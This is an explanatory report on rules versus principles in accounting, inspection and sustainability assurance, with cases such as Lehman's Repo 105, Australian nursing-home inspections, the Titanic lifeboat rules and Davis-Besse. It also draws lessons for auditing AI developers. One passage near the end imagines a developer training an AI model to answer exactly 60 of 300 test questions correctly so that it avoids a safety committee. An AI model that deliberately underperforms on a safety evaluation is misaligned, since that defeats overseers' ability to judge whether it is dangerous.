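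However, managers who fail to report weaknesses may face little risk of punishment in practice. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined 659 companies that announced restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them had disclosed material weaknesses beforehand, Global Compliance News reports. According to the American Accounting Association, the study found no evidence that the authorities punished companies for failing to report weaknesses, even where the misstatement was more likely to be intentional. Companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalized. Those companies may have had worse problems, but admitting a weakness also makes it harder for managers to claim they didn't know about it.

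## Are detailed rules easier to check than broad principles?

Detailed rules can be harder to check reliably than broad principles, even though a leak-rate limit in a nuclear plant's licence looks easier to check than a company's commitment to integrity. In one comparison, nursing-home inspectors agreed with each other more closely when they applied a few broad standards than when they applied hundreds of specific ones. American companies have also repeatedly arranged their business to fall just outside precise accounting rules.

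### Deciding before or after the event

The usual legal distinction between rules and standards comes from Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) and is based on timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or inspector decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 60 is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Accountants call the second kind a principle, since an accounting standard can contain both rules and principles. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question, because a rule can be short and simple.

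Rules usually take more work to write than principles, because someone has to decide the answers in advance, but less work to apply. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 units of work to write and 1 unit each time someone applies it, while a principle takes 100 to write and 10 to apply. After n uses, the rule has taken 1,000 + n units and the principle 100 + 10n. The totals are equal at 100 uses, when each is 1,100, and the rule takes less work only after that. Each time a company works out what it must do counts as a use, and so does each inspection. A rule for thousands of companies will therefore pass 100 uses quickly, but a rule that one company writes for itself and an auditor checks once a year may never reach 100.

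This calculation leaves out the cost of wrong answers. The rule in this example saves 9 units per use. If it gives the wrong result in one more case out of 20 than the principle would, and each mistake costs 200 units, the extra mistakes cost an average of 10 units per use. The rule then costs more than the principle, however often it is used.

It also assumes that lawmakers write the rule once. By 2003, American guidance on leases had grown to 16 statements and interpretations from the FASB, nine technical bulletins and more than 30 rulings on specific issues. The guidance on derivatives ran to over 800 pages. Much of this growth came from companies changing what they do once they know a rule's exact limits, which is a third omission.

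### A lease at 89.9%

Until 2019, an American company that leased equipment could often keep the debt off its balance sheet. It had to record the lease as a debt if the lease met any of four tests, two of which used percentages. A lease met one of these if it lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life, and the other if the present value of the payments (their worth today after allowing for interest) was at least 90% of the asset's fair value.

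Suppose a company wants a $1 million machine that will last ten years. It leases the machine for seven years at 8% interest, pays at the end of each year, and has no right to keep the machine afterwards. Annual payments of about $172,865 have a present value of $900,000, or 90% of the machine's value, so the company must record that much debt. If each payment is $192 lower, the present value falls to 89.9% and the company records no debt. Every auditor who checks the calculation will get the same answer, but the balance sheet now omits an obligation worth nearly $900,000, and readers have to look for it in the notes.

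Merger accounting had a similar threshold. A company could qualify for a method called pooling of interests, which carried over the old book values, only if it acquired at least 90% of another company by exchanging shares. In an example from the SEC's staff, the same acquisition adds $300 to the buyer's first-year profit under pooling and $200 under the alternative, although the cash flows are identical.

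The FASB has since abolished pooling and put nearly all leases on the balance sheet. Christensen, Linsmeier and Wangerin, in *Do Reporting Incentives and Consequences Change under the New Lease Accounting Standard?*, find that companies worried about how debt affects their borrowing costs now have less reason, but still some, to prefer operating leases, which used to stay off the balance sheet. American rules still sort leases into two types. The new test is whether a lease covers a "major part" of the asset's life or "substantially all" of its value, but under the guidance 75% and 90% are reasonable readings of those phrases.

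### Enron's 3% and Lehman's 105%

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, used special-purpose entities, which are separate companies or partnerships set up for a narrow purpose such as holding one asset. A company could leave such an entity's debts out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity, had put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets, and kept that money at risk. The entity could borrow the other 97%.

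Enron failed even this test in some cases. In 1997 a partnership called Chewco, managed by an Enron employee, paid $383 million for a stake in one of Enron's joint ventures. Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity, or 3% of the price. An investigation for Enron's board, led by William Powers, reported in 2002 that nearly all of this money had come from Barclays Bank as loans made to look like equity, and that Barclays had required $6.6 million in cash as security. Even if the rest counted as equity, only about $4.9 million was at risk, or 1.3% of the price. Enron had to restate its accounts from 1997 to include Chewco and the joint venture, which added $628 million to its reported debt for 2000. The numerical threshold made the breach easy to prove once investigators had the documents, but Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, said nobody had told it about the cash security.

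Enron followed the letter of the rule more closely in other vehicles. A partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer invested $30 million in the first of four entities known as the Raptors and soon received $41 million back. Enron treated the payment as a return on the investment, so the $30 million formally remained invested even though the partnership had already recovered its money.

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, exploited less exact wording. Banks often raise cash through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they hand over securities and promise to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan. At the time, a bank could instead record a sale if it had given up control of the securities. It kept control only if it held enough cash to pay "substantially all" of the cost of replacing them, and the guidance described 98%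 as clearly enough.

In the deals it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. The cash covered only about 95% of the replacement cost, so Lehman recorded a sale and used the money to pay other debts just before the end of the quarter. The deals removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in the second quarter of 2008. A few days later, Lehman borrowed again to buy the securities back. The 105% figure was not in the accounting standard; Lehman had treated an example in the guidance as a fixed threshold and gone past it.

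Nobody has settled whether Repo 105 met the test for a sale. Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, left the question open in his 2010 report. He found enough evidence to support claims that senior officers had misled investors by not disclosing the practice, and that the auditor, Ernst & Young, had been negligent. Ernst & Young defended its work. Lehman could not find an American law firm that would call the transfers true sales, so it carried them out through London, where a law firm gave that opinion under English law. The FASB removed the test about replacement cash in 2011.

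### The SEC staff's alternative

After Enron, Congress told the SEC's staff to study whether American accounting should rely more on principles. In July 2003 the staff recommended what they called "objectives-oriented" standards. Each would state its aim and give enough guidance for companies to apply it consistently, with few exceptions and no percentage tests. The staff argued that such tests make accounts look more comparable than they are, because two nearly identical deals can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff.

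The SEC's staff also rejected principles with no guidance. Companies once had to record a loss when an asset's value was "impaired", for example, but had no guidance on how to decide when that had happened. The staff thought their approach might need less judgment than either extreme, since companies and auditors would no longer have to work out which of several conflicting exceptions applied. They acknowledged that nobody could test this directly before the approach was adopted.

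Support for principles can weaken when people see what they would lose. Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, told Accounting Today that nine out of ten people say they favour principles (*SEC weighs in for principles*). When Turner asks whether they would give up their choice between LIFO and FIFO, two ways of valuing inventory, "a lot of hands come down". The labels "rules-based" and "principles-based" can also mislead. Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, argues that neither label fairly describes a whole complex system. Within American GAAP, for instance, accounting for leases and accounting for inventory differ in how much they rely on rules or principles.

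### Can auditors hold the line?

A more practical objection is that an auditor who can cite only a principle may find it hard to refuse a client. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley provide some evidence from a survey of 253 audit managers and partners, who described 515 attempts by clients to manage their earnings, meaning to push the reported figures in a direction that suited them. The table gives the share of attempts that the auditor made the client correct, based on figures in Nelson's *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (2002). In a structured attempt, the client changed the timing or nature of a deal, as in the lease example, instead of relying on a favourable estimate.

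| Accounting standard | Attempt not structured | Attempt structured |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Precise | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) |

Precise standards helped auditors when the client had not planned around them, because the auditor could point to a specific requirement, but they protected clients who had. Many of these planned deals complied with the standard, so the 15% doesn't mean that the auditors were careless. The sample includes only cases that auditors noticed and chose to describe, so the percentages don't measure how often each outcome occurs in practice. The two cells for structured attempts also contain few cases.

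Experiments that Nelson reviews mostly support the objection. Audit partners were more willing to let clients report higher income under a vaguer standard. In another experiment, audit managers were more likely to accept aggressive accounting when there was no authoritative guidance and the client's audit committee was weak. But more exact wording did not always help. Tax preparers who had to meet a stricter test read the evidence more generously and made equally aggressive decisions.

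Auditors became more conservative about a vague requirement when the client posed a higher risk of lawsuits and damage to the auditors' reputation. Nelson concludes that regulators who want accurate or cautious accounts should make standards too imprecise to offer a safe harbour and enforce them vigorously. Without enforcement, a principle would leave auditors in much the same position as before 1933, when directors could look for a more amenable auditor.

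The people who prepare accounts may respond differently from auditors. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments asking chief financial officers to classify a lease under a more or less precise standard. Under the less precise standard, they agreed with one another more and reported less aggressively. A strong audit committee restrained them only when the standard was precise. One plausible explanation is that a precise rule helps an executive defend an aggressive choice, while a principle leaves them worrying that someone will challenge it later. But the decisions were hypothetical, with no bonus or loan at stake. The executives were also deciding how to report a transaction, so their agreement is only indirect evidence about whether two outside reviewers would agree.

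### Inspecting nursing homes

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) provides more direct evidence by comparing nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, which governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated. The standards required, for example, a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity, but inspectors had no detailed procedures for judging either. The researchers expected the results to be unreliable.

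They tested this at 50 homes in two states. While the official team of two or three inspectors assessed a home, an experienced nurse assessed it alone, and the two sides were not allowed to discuss the standards. Each side graded every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. On the homelike environment, the two sides gave the same grade in 88% of homes, rising to 94% after they compared notes. Before any discussion, the correlation between their total scores was 0.93, out of a maximum of 1.

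American inspectors had far more to check. There were over 500 federal standards by 1986, and with state rules added, most inspectors were responsible for more than a thousand. In three American studies, two teams visited the same homes.

| Where | Homes | Time between visits | Overlap in the problems cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
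| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |

These percentages are not comparable with the Australian 88%, which counts agreement on passes as well as failures. If the Wisconsin inspectors had 500 standards to rate at each home, the two teams gave the same rating about 96% of the time, because both passed the homes on nearly everything. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.13. The Australian results don't depend on easy passes, since fewer than half the homes passed on 12 of the 31 standards, and the two sides agreed about failing grades as often as about passing ones.

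The timing of the visits is harder to rule out as an explanation. Overlap was highest in the one American study where both teams visited together, as the Australian raters did. Homes can change in a month, but one would expect them to fix problems after the first visit, yet in both Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more.

### Why a shorter list might work better

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched 103 inspections in the two countries, and they base much of their explanation on what they saw. American teams couldn't consider hundreds of standards one by one, so they agreed on what was wrong with a home, searched for a regulation to cite, and passed the home on everything else without discussing it. Two teams could notice the same problem and cite different regulations for it. One team passed a home on every dietary standard because the food problems were so serious that it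 wanted a dietician to examine them two weeks later. Australian teams went through all 31 standards together, listed the evidence for and against each, and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers.

Asking about results for residents also helped inspectors agree. Two inspectors may never agree on what good food is, but they can agree on whether the residents like it. A specific rule can conflict with its own purpose, and then the outcome depends on who is inspecting. In Chicago, an inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which the rules prohibited. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them, so the inspector ignored the breach but warned the managers that another inspector might cite it.

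The researchers thought that fixed procedures and random samples of residents made matters worse by discouraging inspectors from following up signs of neglect. Some American inspectors secretly added neglected residents to the sample. Managers also learned what inspectors counted. "Give us the rules and we'll play the game," one administrator said. If inspectors recorded attendance at activities, for example, staff could wheel in sleeping residents.

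The two researchers conceded that their conclusion about the countries "may simply not be true", because every study was small and had design flaws. They also suspected that inspectors from different Australian states would agree less than those trained in the same one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broad wording either, because Australia had fewer standards as well as vaguer ones, and 93% of its directors of nursing had attended a course on what they meant. An earlier experiment in Wisconsin found fairly good agreement, with a reliability coefficient of 0.78, when professionals rated homes on just 11 criteria. This suggests that the length of the American list explains much of the poor agreement among inspectors using it. None of the studies tested a short list of precise rules, which might have produced even better agreement.

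Australian inspectors also agreed with each other partly because they checked less thoroughly. American inspectors systematically watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors did not do this, so they missed the same errors. The researchers recommended that Australia adopt some of these systematic observations.

### Which matters suit which form?

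A precise rule works well when the easiest way to satisfy it also achieves its purpose. A manufacturer who uses thicker plate to pass the boiler formula has built a stronger boiler, but a company that trims its lease payments by $192 a year still owes almost the same amount. Frequent use and direct measurement make a rule easier to apply, but they do little to prevent this kind of avoidance.

Principles are more useful where circumstances vary too much to list in advance and reviewers can examine the result, as with residents' privacy. They seem to need reviewers with similar training who record their reasons for every finding. They also need reviewers who can object without risking their income. The nursing-home inspectors worked for the government, whereas companies pay their auditors, so the Australian result may not apply to audits without the kind of enforcement that Nelson recommends.

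A single requirement can combine detailed rules with a broad principle. In the earlier example of a 300-question test for an AI model, a developer might train a model to answer exactly 60 questions correctly and so avoid the safety committee. Rules could still specify which version staff test and who must sign before release, and a principle could require the committee to consider any other evidence that the model is dangerous and to record why it consented.

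## What happened when sustainability reports were audited before standards matured?

Sustainability reports contain a company's figures and claims on topics such as greenhouse gas emissions, water use and working conditions. Large companies were paying outsiders to check these reports well before anyone agreed on what they should contain, which makes this the closest precedent for auditing AI developers now. Most of the world's largest companies already buy this service, which accountants call sustainability assurance, but the general international standard for carrying it out applies only to periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

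### Choosing the criteria

A company that wanted to publish a sustainability report could choose among several voluntary schemes.

| Scheme | First version | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) | 2000 | The company's effects on the economy, the environment and people |
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | 2001 | How to calculate emissions |
| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) | 2017 | Financial risks from climate change |
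| Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) | 2018 | Issues likely to affect investors, industry by industry |

Companies could also combine reporting schemes. Morrison (2026), in *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve*, reports that 90% of large companies worldwide used or cited more than one in 2024. Among large American companies, 86% cited SASB, 82% TCFD and 66% GRI. Managers had similar freedom over their financial accounts before 1933.

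Companies wrote their own criteria if no scheme suited them. The biscuit maker Lotus Bakeries set out criteria in its annual report and hired a firm to check selected figures for 2022 against them. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) includes a section of reporting criteria just before the accountant's report. The reviewer has to judge whether such criteria are suitable. The auditor of Fraport, a German airport operator, lists that judgment among the procedures for its limited assurance engagement.

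### What Ernst & Young concluded about Alphabet

Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on its 2025 environmental figures, signed on 22 June 2026. The accountants checked selected figures for emissions, energy and water, but not Alphabet's environmental ambitions or its progress towards them, and they give no conclusion on the rest of its annual environmental report. Two headline claims in Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) are that the company contracted 12 gigawatts of clean energy and avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions, but neither figure appears in the main schedule that the accountants reviewed.

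The criteria for emissions are the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's standards. For total energy use, Alphabet applied most of a GRI disclosure but left out the part on energy sold. It wrote its own definitions for water use and for the share of its electricity from renewable sources.

Alphabet puts that share at 100%. It divides the renewable electricity it procured over the year, including the renewable part of local grids, by its total consumption worldwide, so a surplus in one region can make up for a shortfall in another. The regional emissions figures suggest that this matters, since counting Alphabet's clean energy purchases reduces its emissions from purchased energy by 93% in North America but only 16% in Asia Pacific. The 100% figure can be correct under Alphabet's definition even though many of its data centres don't run on clean power.

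Even a codified standard can allow very different figures. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, Alphabet calculates its emissions from purchased energy in two ways. It gets 15.1 million tonnes using the average carbon intensity of the local grids, and 2.8 million when it takes account of its clean energy contracts. Alphabet publishes both figures but uses the smaller one in its total for operational emissions. Two reviewers could agree on both figures and still disagree about which better describes the company's effect on the climate.

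Emissions elsewhere in Alphabet's supply chain and from the use of its products total 15.9 million tonnes, a figure that depends heavily on estimates. Data from suppliers and other business partners covers only about 2% of the emissions from purchased goods and services. For the rest, Alphabet uses methods such as multiplying its spending by an average emission factor. Ernst & Young warns that "different but acceptable measurement techniques can result in materially different measurements".

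The engagement provided limited assurance. The accountants mainly questioned staff, looked for unusual figures and studied how the company collects its data. They conclude that they "are not aware of any material modifications that should be made" to the figures. A reader can infer that a fairly light check against the stated methods found nothing seriously wrong. Other limited engagements go further. The reviewers of selected 2024 figures from the lift maker Schindler also repeated calculations and visited two sites.

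### More assurance, but no deeper

The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two other accountancy bodies have tracked the reports of about 1,400 of the largest companies in 22 jurisdictions. The table combines IFAC (2023) with the 2024 figures that Morrison gives.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies that obtained some assurance | 51% | 64% | 75% |
| Share of engagements that were limited | 83% | 80% | 83% |
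| Share of engagements carried out by audit firms | 63% | 57% | 59% |

Over five years, the share of companies that had their sustainability information assured rose by almost half, but the share of engagements that gave limited assurance was the same at the end as at the start. In the United States, 88% of reporting companies had some assurance in 2024, and 99% of the assurance reports gave limited assurance. American companies published the assured information an average of 124 days after the auditor's report on their accounts.

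The 75% can mislead, because IFAC counts a company as assured even if the reviewer checked only a single emissions figure. IFAC (2024) found that 97% of companies with assurance had it for their greenhouse gas figures, but only 51% had it for all four categories of information that the researchers tracked. Emissions had the longest-established method of calculation, which may be why so many companies had them checked, though investors and governments were also more interested in emissions than in most other topics.

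Reviewers did not all follow the same rules either. In 2021, 95% of audit firms' engagements used ISAE 3000, compared with 38% of other providers' engagements. Two companies could therefore both advertise "assured" figures even though their reviewers had followed different rules on evidence and reporting.

None of these figures shows whether assurance makes the reported data more accurate. Companies that choose to pay for assurance may already have had better records, so a simple comparison with other companies could overstate its effect. Counting corrections doesn't solve the problem, because a good reviewer may find old errors and lead a company to publish more corrections. A lower cost of capital would be ambiguous too. Investors might charge a company less because they trust its figures more, or because it is well run and well-run companies tend to buy assurance. As with the boiler code,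 a fairer test would need a law that required assurance for some companies but not for similar ones.

### Why ESG ratings disagree

Critics of sustainability reporting often point to disagreements among the agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six of these agencies in *Aggregate Confusion*. An earlier version of the study covered five agencies and found an average correlation of 0.61 between two agencies' ratings, according to MIT Sloan.

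The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56%):** The agencies assess the same topic with different indicators. One might check whether a company has a code of conduct, while another counts incidents.
- **Scope (38%):** The agencies include different topics, such as lobbying.
- **Weight (6%):** The agencies give the same topics different importance.

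They also found that an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores on particular topics, and that a favorable view tended to raise them.

A rating agency chooses its own questions and data and gives an opinion on how well a company performs, whereas an assurance firm checks whether the company prepared its figures in line with stated criteria. Six agencies could rate Alphabet differently while all accepting its emissions figures, so the study doesn't show that assurance firms would disagree with each other. It does suggest that reviewers could disagree if they had to judge something as broad as "good labour practices" without agreed criteria. Even if the agencies agreed on which topics to cover and how to weight them, more than half of their disagreement would remain.

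The researchers nevertheless oppose standardising the ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could then manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, favours standardising what companies disclose and leaving investors to interpret it. Berg points out that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome to predict.

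### Common standards

The choice of reporting schemes has since narrowed. The foundation that oversees international accounting standards set up the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in 2021. The new board took over the SASB standards and built on the TCFD's recommendations, but GRI remains separate. In June 2023 the board issued its first two standards, one on sustainability information in general and one on climate. The climate standard generally requires companies to measure emissions with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

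IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026) records that a third of reporting companies cited current or planned use of the ISSB standards in 2024, up from 16% a year earlier. Twenty percent cited the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). Both sets date from 2023, and they remain separate. DLA Piper's *EU consultation on revised ESRS* (2026) notes that the European Commission's draft revision in May brought no substantive alignment with the ISSB.

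These standards supply criteria for the reports, and ISSA 5000, which the IAASB issued in November 2024, covers how to check the reports. It applies to both voluntary and compulsory engagements, and reviewers who are not accountants can use it. It works with any suitable reporting criteria, including a company's own. It also incorporates an older standard for checking greenhouse gas statements, while ISAE 3000 remains in use for other subjects (IAASB, 2025).

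If a company's financial year is the calendar year, 2027 is the first year that ISSA 5000 must cover, so most readers won't see the results until 2028. According to IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000*, 24 jurisdictions had adopted it or a local equivalent by September 2026, some only for voluntary engagements. They included Australia, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom, but no member of the European Union.

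### Europe gives up on reasonable assurance

The European Union went further than most by making both the reports and the assurance compulsory. Under its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), the first group of large companies reported in 2025 on 2024 data. Reviewers had to give limited assurance, and the Commission was to consider moving to reasonable assurance later. H2A (2023), the French audit regulator, says this gradual approach was meant to allow "the progressive development of the assurance market". The eventual aim was to make sustainability information about as dependable as financial information, according to ASSET (2024), a training text.

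Companies began publishing sustainability reports before the European assurance standard was ready. The European Union's *Article 26a Assurance standards for sustainability reporting* let each country apply its own standard until the Commission adopted one. Companies soon complained about the reviewers' work and about the cost and complexity of the reporting rules.

In 2025 the EU postponed some of the requirements through a "stop-the-clock" directive (A&O Shearman, *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ*). It then permanently reduced them in a package called Omnibus I. The table compares the original rules with those that followed. It draws on Eubelius, a law firm, for the earlier size thresholds, and on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026).

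| | Original rules | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Most listed companies, and others that meet two of three tests: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover, 250 employees | Companies with turnover above €450 million and more than 1,000 employees |
| Standard for limited assurance | Due by 1 October 2026 | Due by 1 July 2027 |
| Standard for reasonable assurance | Due by 1 October 2028, if feasible | Dropped |

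The EU said it dropped reasonable assurance to avoid raising companies' costs. It also acknowledged that the lack of a harmonised assurance standard had contributed to companies' problems. One concern was that reviewers were inadvertently encouraging companies to report unnecessary information, or to spend too much on deciding which topics were material. A likely explanation is that reviewers who don't know how much evidence is enough ask for more to be safe.

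The EU has also cut the reporting criteria. XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that the revised standards have over 60% fewer mandatory disclosures. They came into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years from 2027, though companies may use them for 2026.

As of December 2026, the assurance standard is still a draft. The Commission opened a consultation on 12 November that runs until 18 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026). The draft adapts ISSA 5000 to European law. Accountancy Europe (2026) says additions may be needed on subjects including "double materiality", the requirement to report both how a company affects the world and how sustainability issues affect the company. Meanwhile, companies continue to publish assured reports, and EFRAG (2026), which advises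 the Commission on reporting standards, examined 905 of them for the 2025 financial year.

### Did starting early help?

One view is that early assurance gave readers false comfort. A company could pay for a light check of one favourable figure and then mention "independent assurance" in a report full of unchecked claims. Ernst & Young states the limits of its work plainly in its letter, but readers have to find the letter and understand the difference between a review and an audit. The comfort isn't always false, since even limited assurance can catch a wrong unit or a missing site. How much readers should rely on it depends on details that the word "assured" leaves out, such as which claims were checked and how thoroughly.

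A more favourable view is that early assurance gave reviewers the practice and companies the record-keeping that later standards needed. ISSA 5000 offers some support for this, because it built on an existing standard for greenhouse gas statements and on years of work under ISAE 3000. The case that early assurance also helped develop the reporting criteria is weaker. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol was available before most companies had their emissions checked, and the ISSB drew mainly on reporting schemes designed for investors. Assurance seems to have spread fastest where usable criteria already existed.

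Demand for assurance also did not lead to demand for more thorough checks. IFAC's researchers attribute much of the growth in assurance in 2024 to new legal requirements in Turkey and India, according to Morrison, and most assurance is still limited. Europe had planned for its reviewers to gain experience and then move up to reasonable assurance, but it abandoned that plan before finishing its standard for limited assurance.

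## How can a company meet the standard and still be unsafe?

A company can meet even a mature written standard and still be unsafe if the standard doesn't cover the danger. Some companies arrange this on purpose, for example by designing leases to fall just below an accounting threshold. It can also happen when technology outgrows a rule, a measurement misses the hazard, or a certificate covers a company's procedures but not the state of its building.

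### Lifeboat rules that stopped at 10,000 tons

When the Titanic sank in April 1912, it had 2,201 people on board and lifeboat places for 1,178. Lord Mersey, who led the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, nonetheless concluded in its *Findings of the Court* that the ship had complied with safety law when it left its last port.

The Board of Trade, the government department responsible for shipping, had issued the lifeboat rules in 1894. A table set the minimum number and capacity of boats according to a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. As the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Board of Trade's Administration* explains, the table stopped at ships of 10,000 tons and upwards, which needed 16 boats with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. If these could not hold everyone, an emigrant ship such as the Titanic had to carry extra boats or rafts with three-quarters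 as much capacity again:

5,500 + (0.75 × 5,500) = 9,625 cubic feet

At 10 cubic feet per person, that is room for 962 people. The standard never required more for a ship above 10,000 tons, however many people it carried.

In 1894 this covered nearly the whole range of ships, since the largest emigrant steamer afloat, the Lucania, measured 12,952 tons. The Titanic measured 46,328 tons. The table compares the lifeboat places it needed and carried with what two groups of advisers proposed in 1911 for a ship of its size.

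| | People |
|---|---|
| Places the rules required | 962 |
| Places the Titanic carried | 1,178 |
| Places under the scale drawn up by the Board's principal ship surveyor | 2,493, or 1,750 with approved watertight compartments |
| Places under the advisory committee's scale | 1,452, or 830 with approved watertight compartments and wireless |
| People on board when it sank | 2,201 |
| People it could lawfully carry | 3,547 |

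On smaller ships, tonnage had been a reasonable substitute for the number of people aboard. A witness told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that the tonnage rules provided lifeboat places for everyone on about 80% of the 521 passenger and emigrant ships then certified. The rules failed on the largest liners, where a sinking could kill the most people.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, had considered changing the rule but advised against it. He told the inquiry that Atlantic liners had an excellent safety record, that newer ships were stronger and had wireless, and that more boats would need extra crew who would have no other work. He also thought the rule could be left alone because owners were already carrying more boats than it required. Mersey saw merit in these reasons but did not think they justified the delay. He took the extra boats as evidence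 that some owners considered the rule insufficient.

The revision that finally began in 1911 could have weakened the rule. According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*, the advisory committee's scale would have let a ship like the Titanic sail with 830 lifeboat places (see table). The Board's reply called for a more thorough revision. It was dated 16 April 1912, the day after the ship sank, but Mersey accepted that officials had started preparing it before the disaster.

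The fault here was in the standard. The owners had obeyed it, so stricter enforcement would not have added any lifeboats. Because the rule was in writing, the inquiry could identify exactly where it failed and propose a fix. In the *Recommendations* of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, Mersey advised basing the number of lifeboats on the number of people a ship would carry, with places for all of them and no reduction for watertight compartments.

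The Titanic carried too few lifeboats, but its crew had also held no boat drill, and at least eight boats left without a full load. The rescuers picked up 712 people, 466 fewer than the boats could hold. A ship with enough places could still have lost many passengers, so Mersey also recommended weekly drills and more thorough inspections.

### A leak below the limit

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a limit that did suit the hazard. Its licence allowed up to the usual 1 gallon per minute of unidentified leakage but banned any leakage through the pressure boundary. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten most of the way through that boundary at one spot on the reactor vessel's head, the steel lid over the reactor.

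The coolant contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. It leaked to the outside of the head through cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the head. The escaping coolant turned to steam and left the acid behind. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the cavity had a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining remained, which Bergendahl's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002) put at about 0.3 inches thick. The lining was not designed to hold back the coolant. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, said that the lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

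The plant's leakage figures gave little sign of this. Unidentified leakage was normally below 0.1 gallons per minute. It reached 0.8 in the winter and spring of 1998–99, mainly because of a temporary change to some valve piping, and then stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 until the plant shut down in February 2002. At 0.2 gallons per minute, a plant's unidentified leaks add up to 288 gallons a day, and a single cracked nozzle may contribute too little to measure. Yet tests had shown that boric acid could corrode steel by about 4 inches a year. At that rate it would get through the head in 20 months, which is less than the two years the plant ran between refuelling shutdowns. The company concluded that the actual corrosion had probably taken several years.

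The plant was therefore in breach of its licence even though its leakage figure was within the limit. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* explains that any known leakage through the pressure boundary would have forced a shutdown. But the routine check could not reveal this leak, just as inspection could not reveal the crack in the Brockton boiler.

Unlike at Brockton, there was plenty of other evidence. Boric acid clogged the air coolers in the reactor building, and staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. They normally changed the filters in the radiation monitors, which help to detect leaks, once a month, but at times had to change them daily. In May 1999 the filters began to collect rust, and a laboratory concluded that it had probably come from "a very small steam leak". The company responded by installing air filters, moving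 the monitors' sampling points, and obtaining a licence amendment that relaxed the requirements for the monitors.

Many NRC staff knew about these symptoms. Regional staff told the task force that they had not recognised them as a potentially significant safety issue, partly because leakage was below the limit and partly because the company offered plausible explanations. Leakage had risen about tenfold in the last four months of 1998, but neither the licence nor the NRC's guidance covered rising leakage that stayed below 1 gallon per minute.

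FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, also misled its regulator, the NRC. In August 2001, after another plant found severe cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked operators to inspect theirs by the end of the year or show that it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002. The NRC prepared a shutdown order but then agreed to let the plant run until 16 February. It later found that FirstEnergy's answers had been wilfully incomplete and inaccurate (*EA-05-071*). It also issued orders against four people, including three former managers, for deliberately misleading it about how thoroughly staff had cleaned and inspected the reactor head.

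In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, including $5 million for restarting the plant in May 2000 without fully investigating and stopping the leak, according to its *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and a grand jury indicted three former employees, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

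The main fault was in the evidence of compliance. The ban on pressure boundary leakage was strict enough, but the routine leak measurement could not show whether the plant was complying, and neither the company nor the NRC connected the other signs of a leak. Enforcement was also weak because the NRC relied on the company's account of the reactor head's condition.

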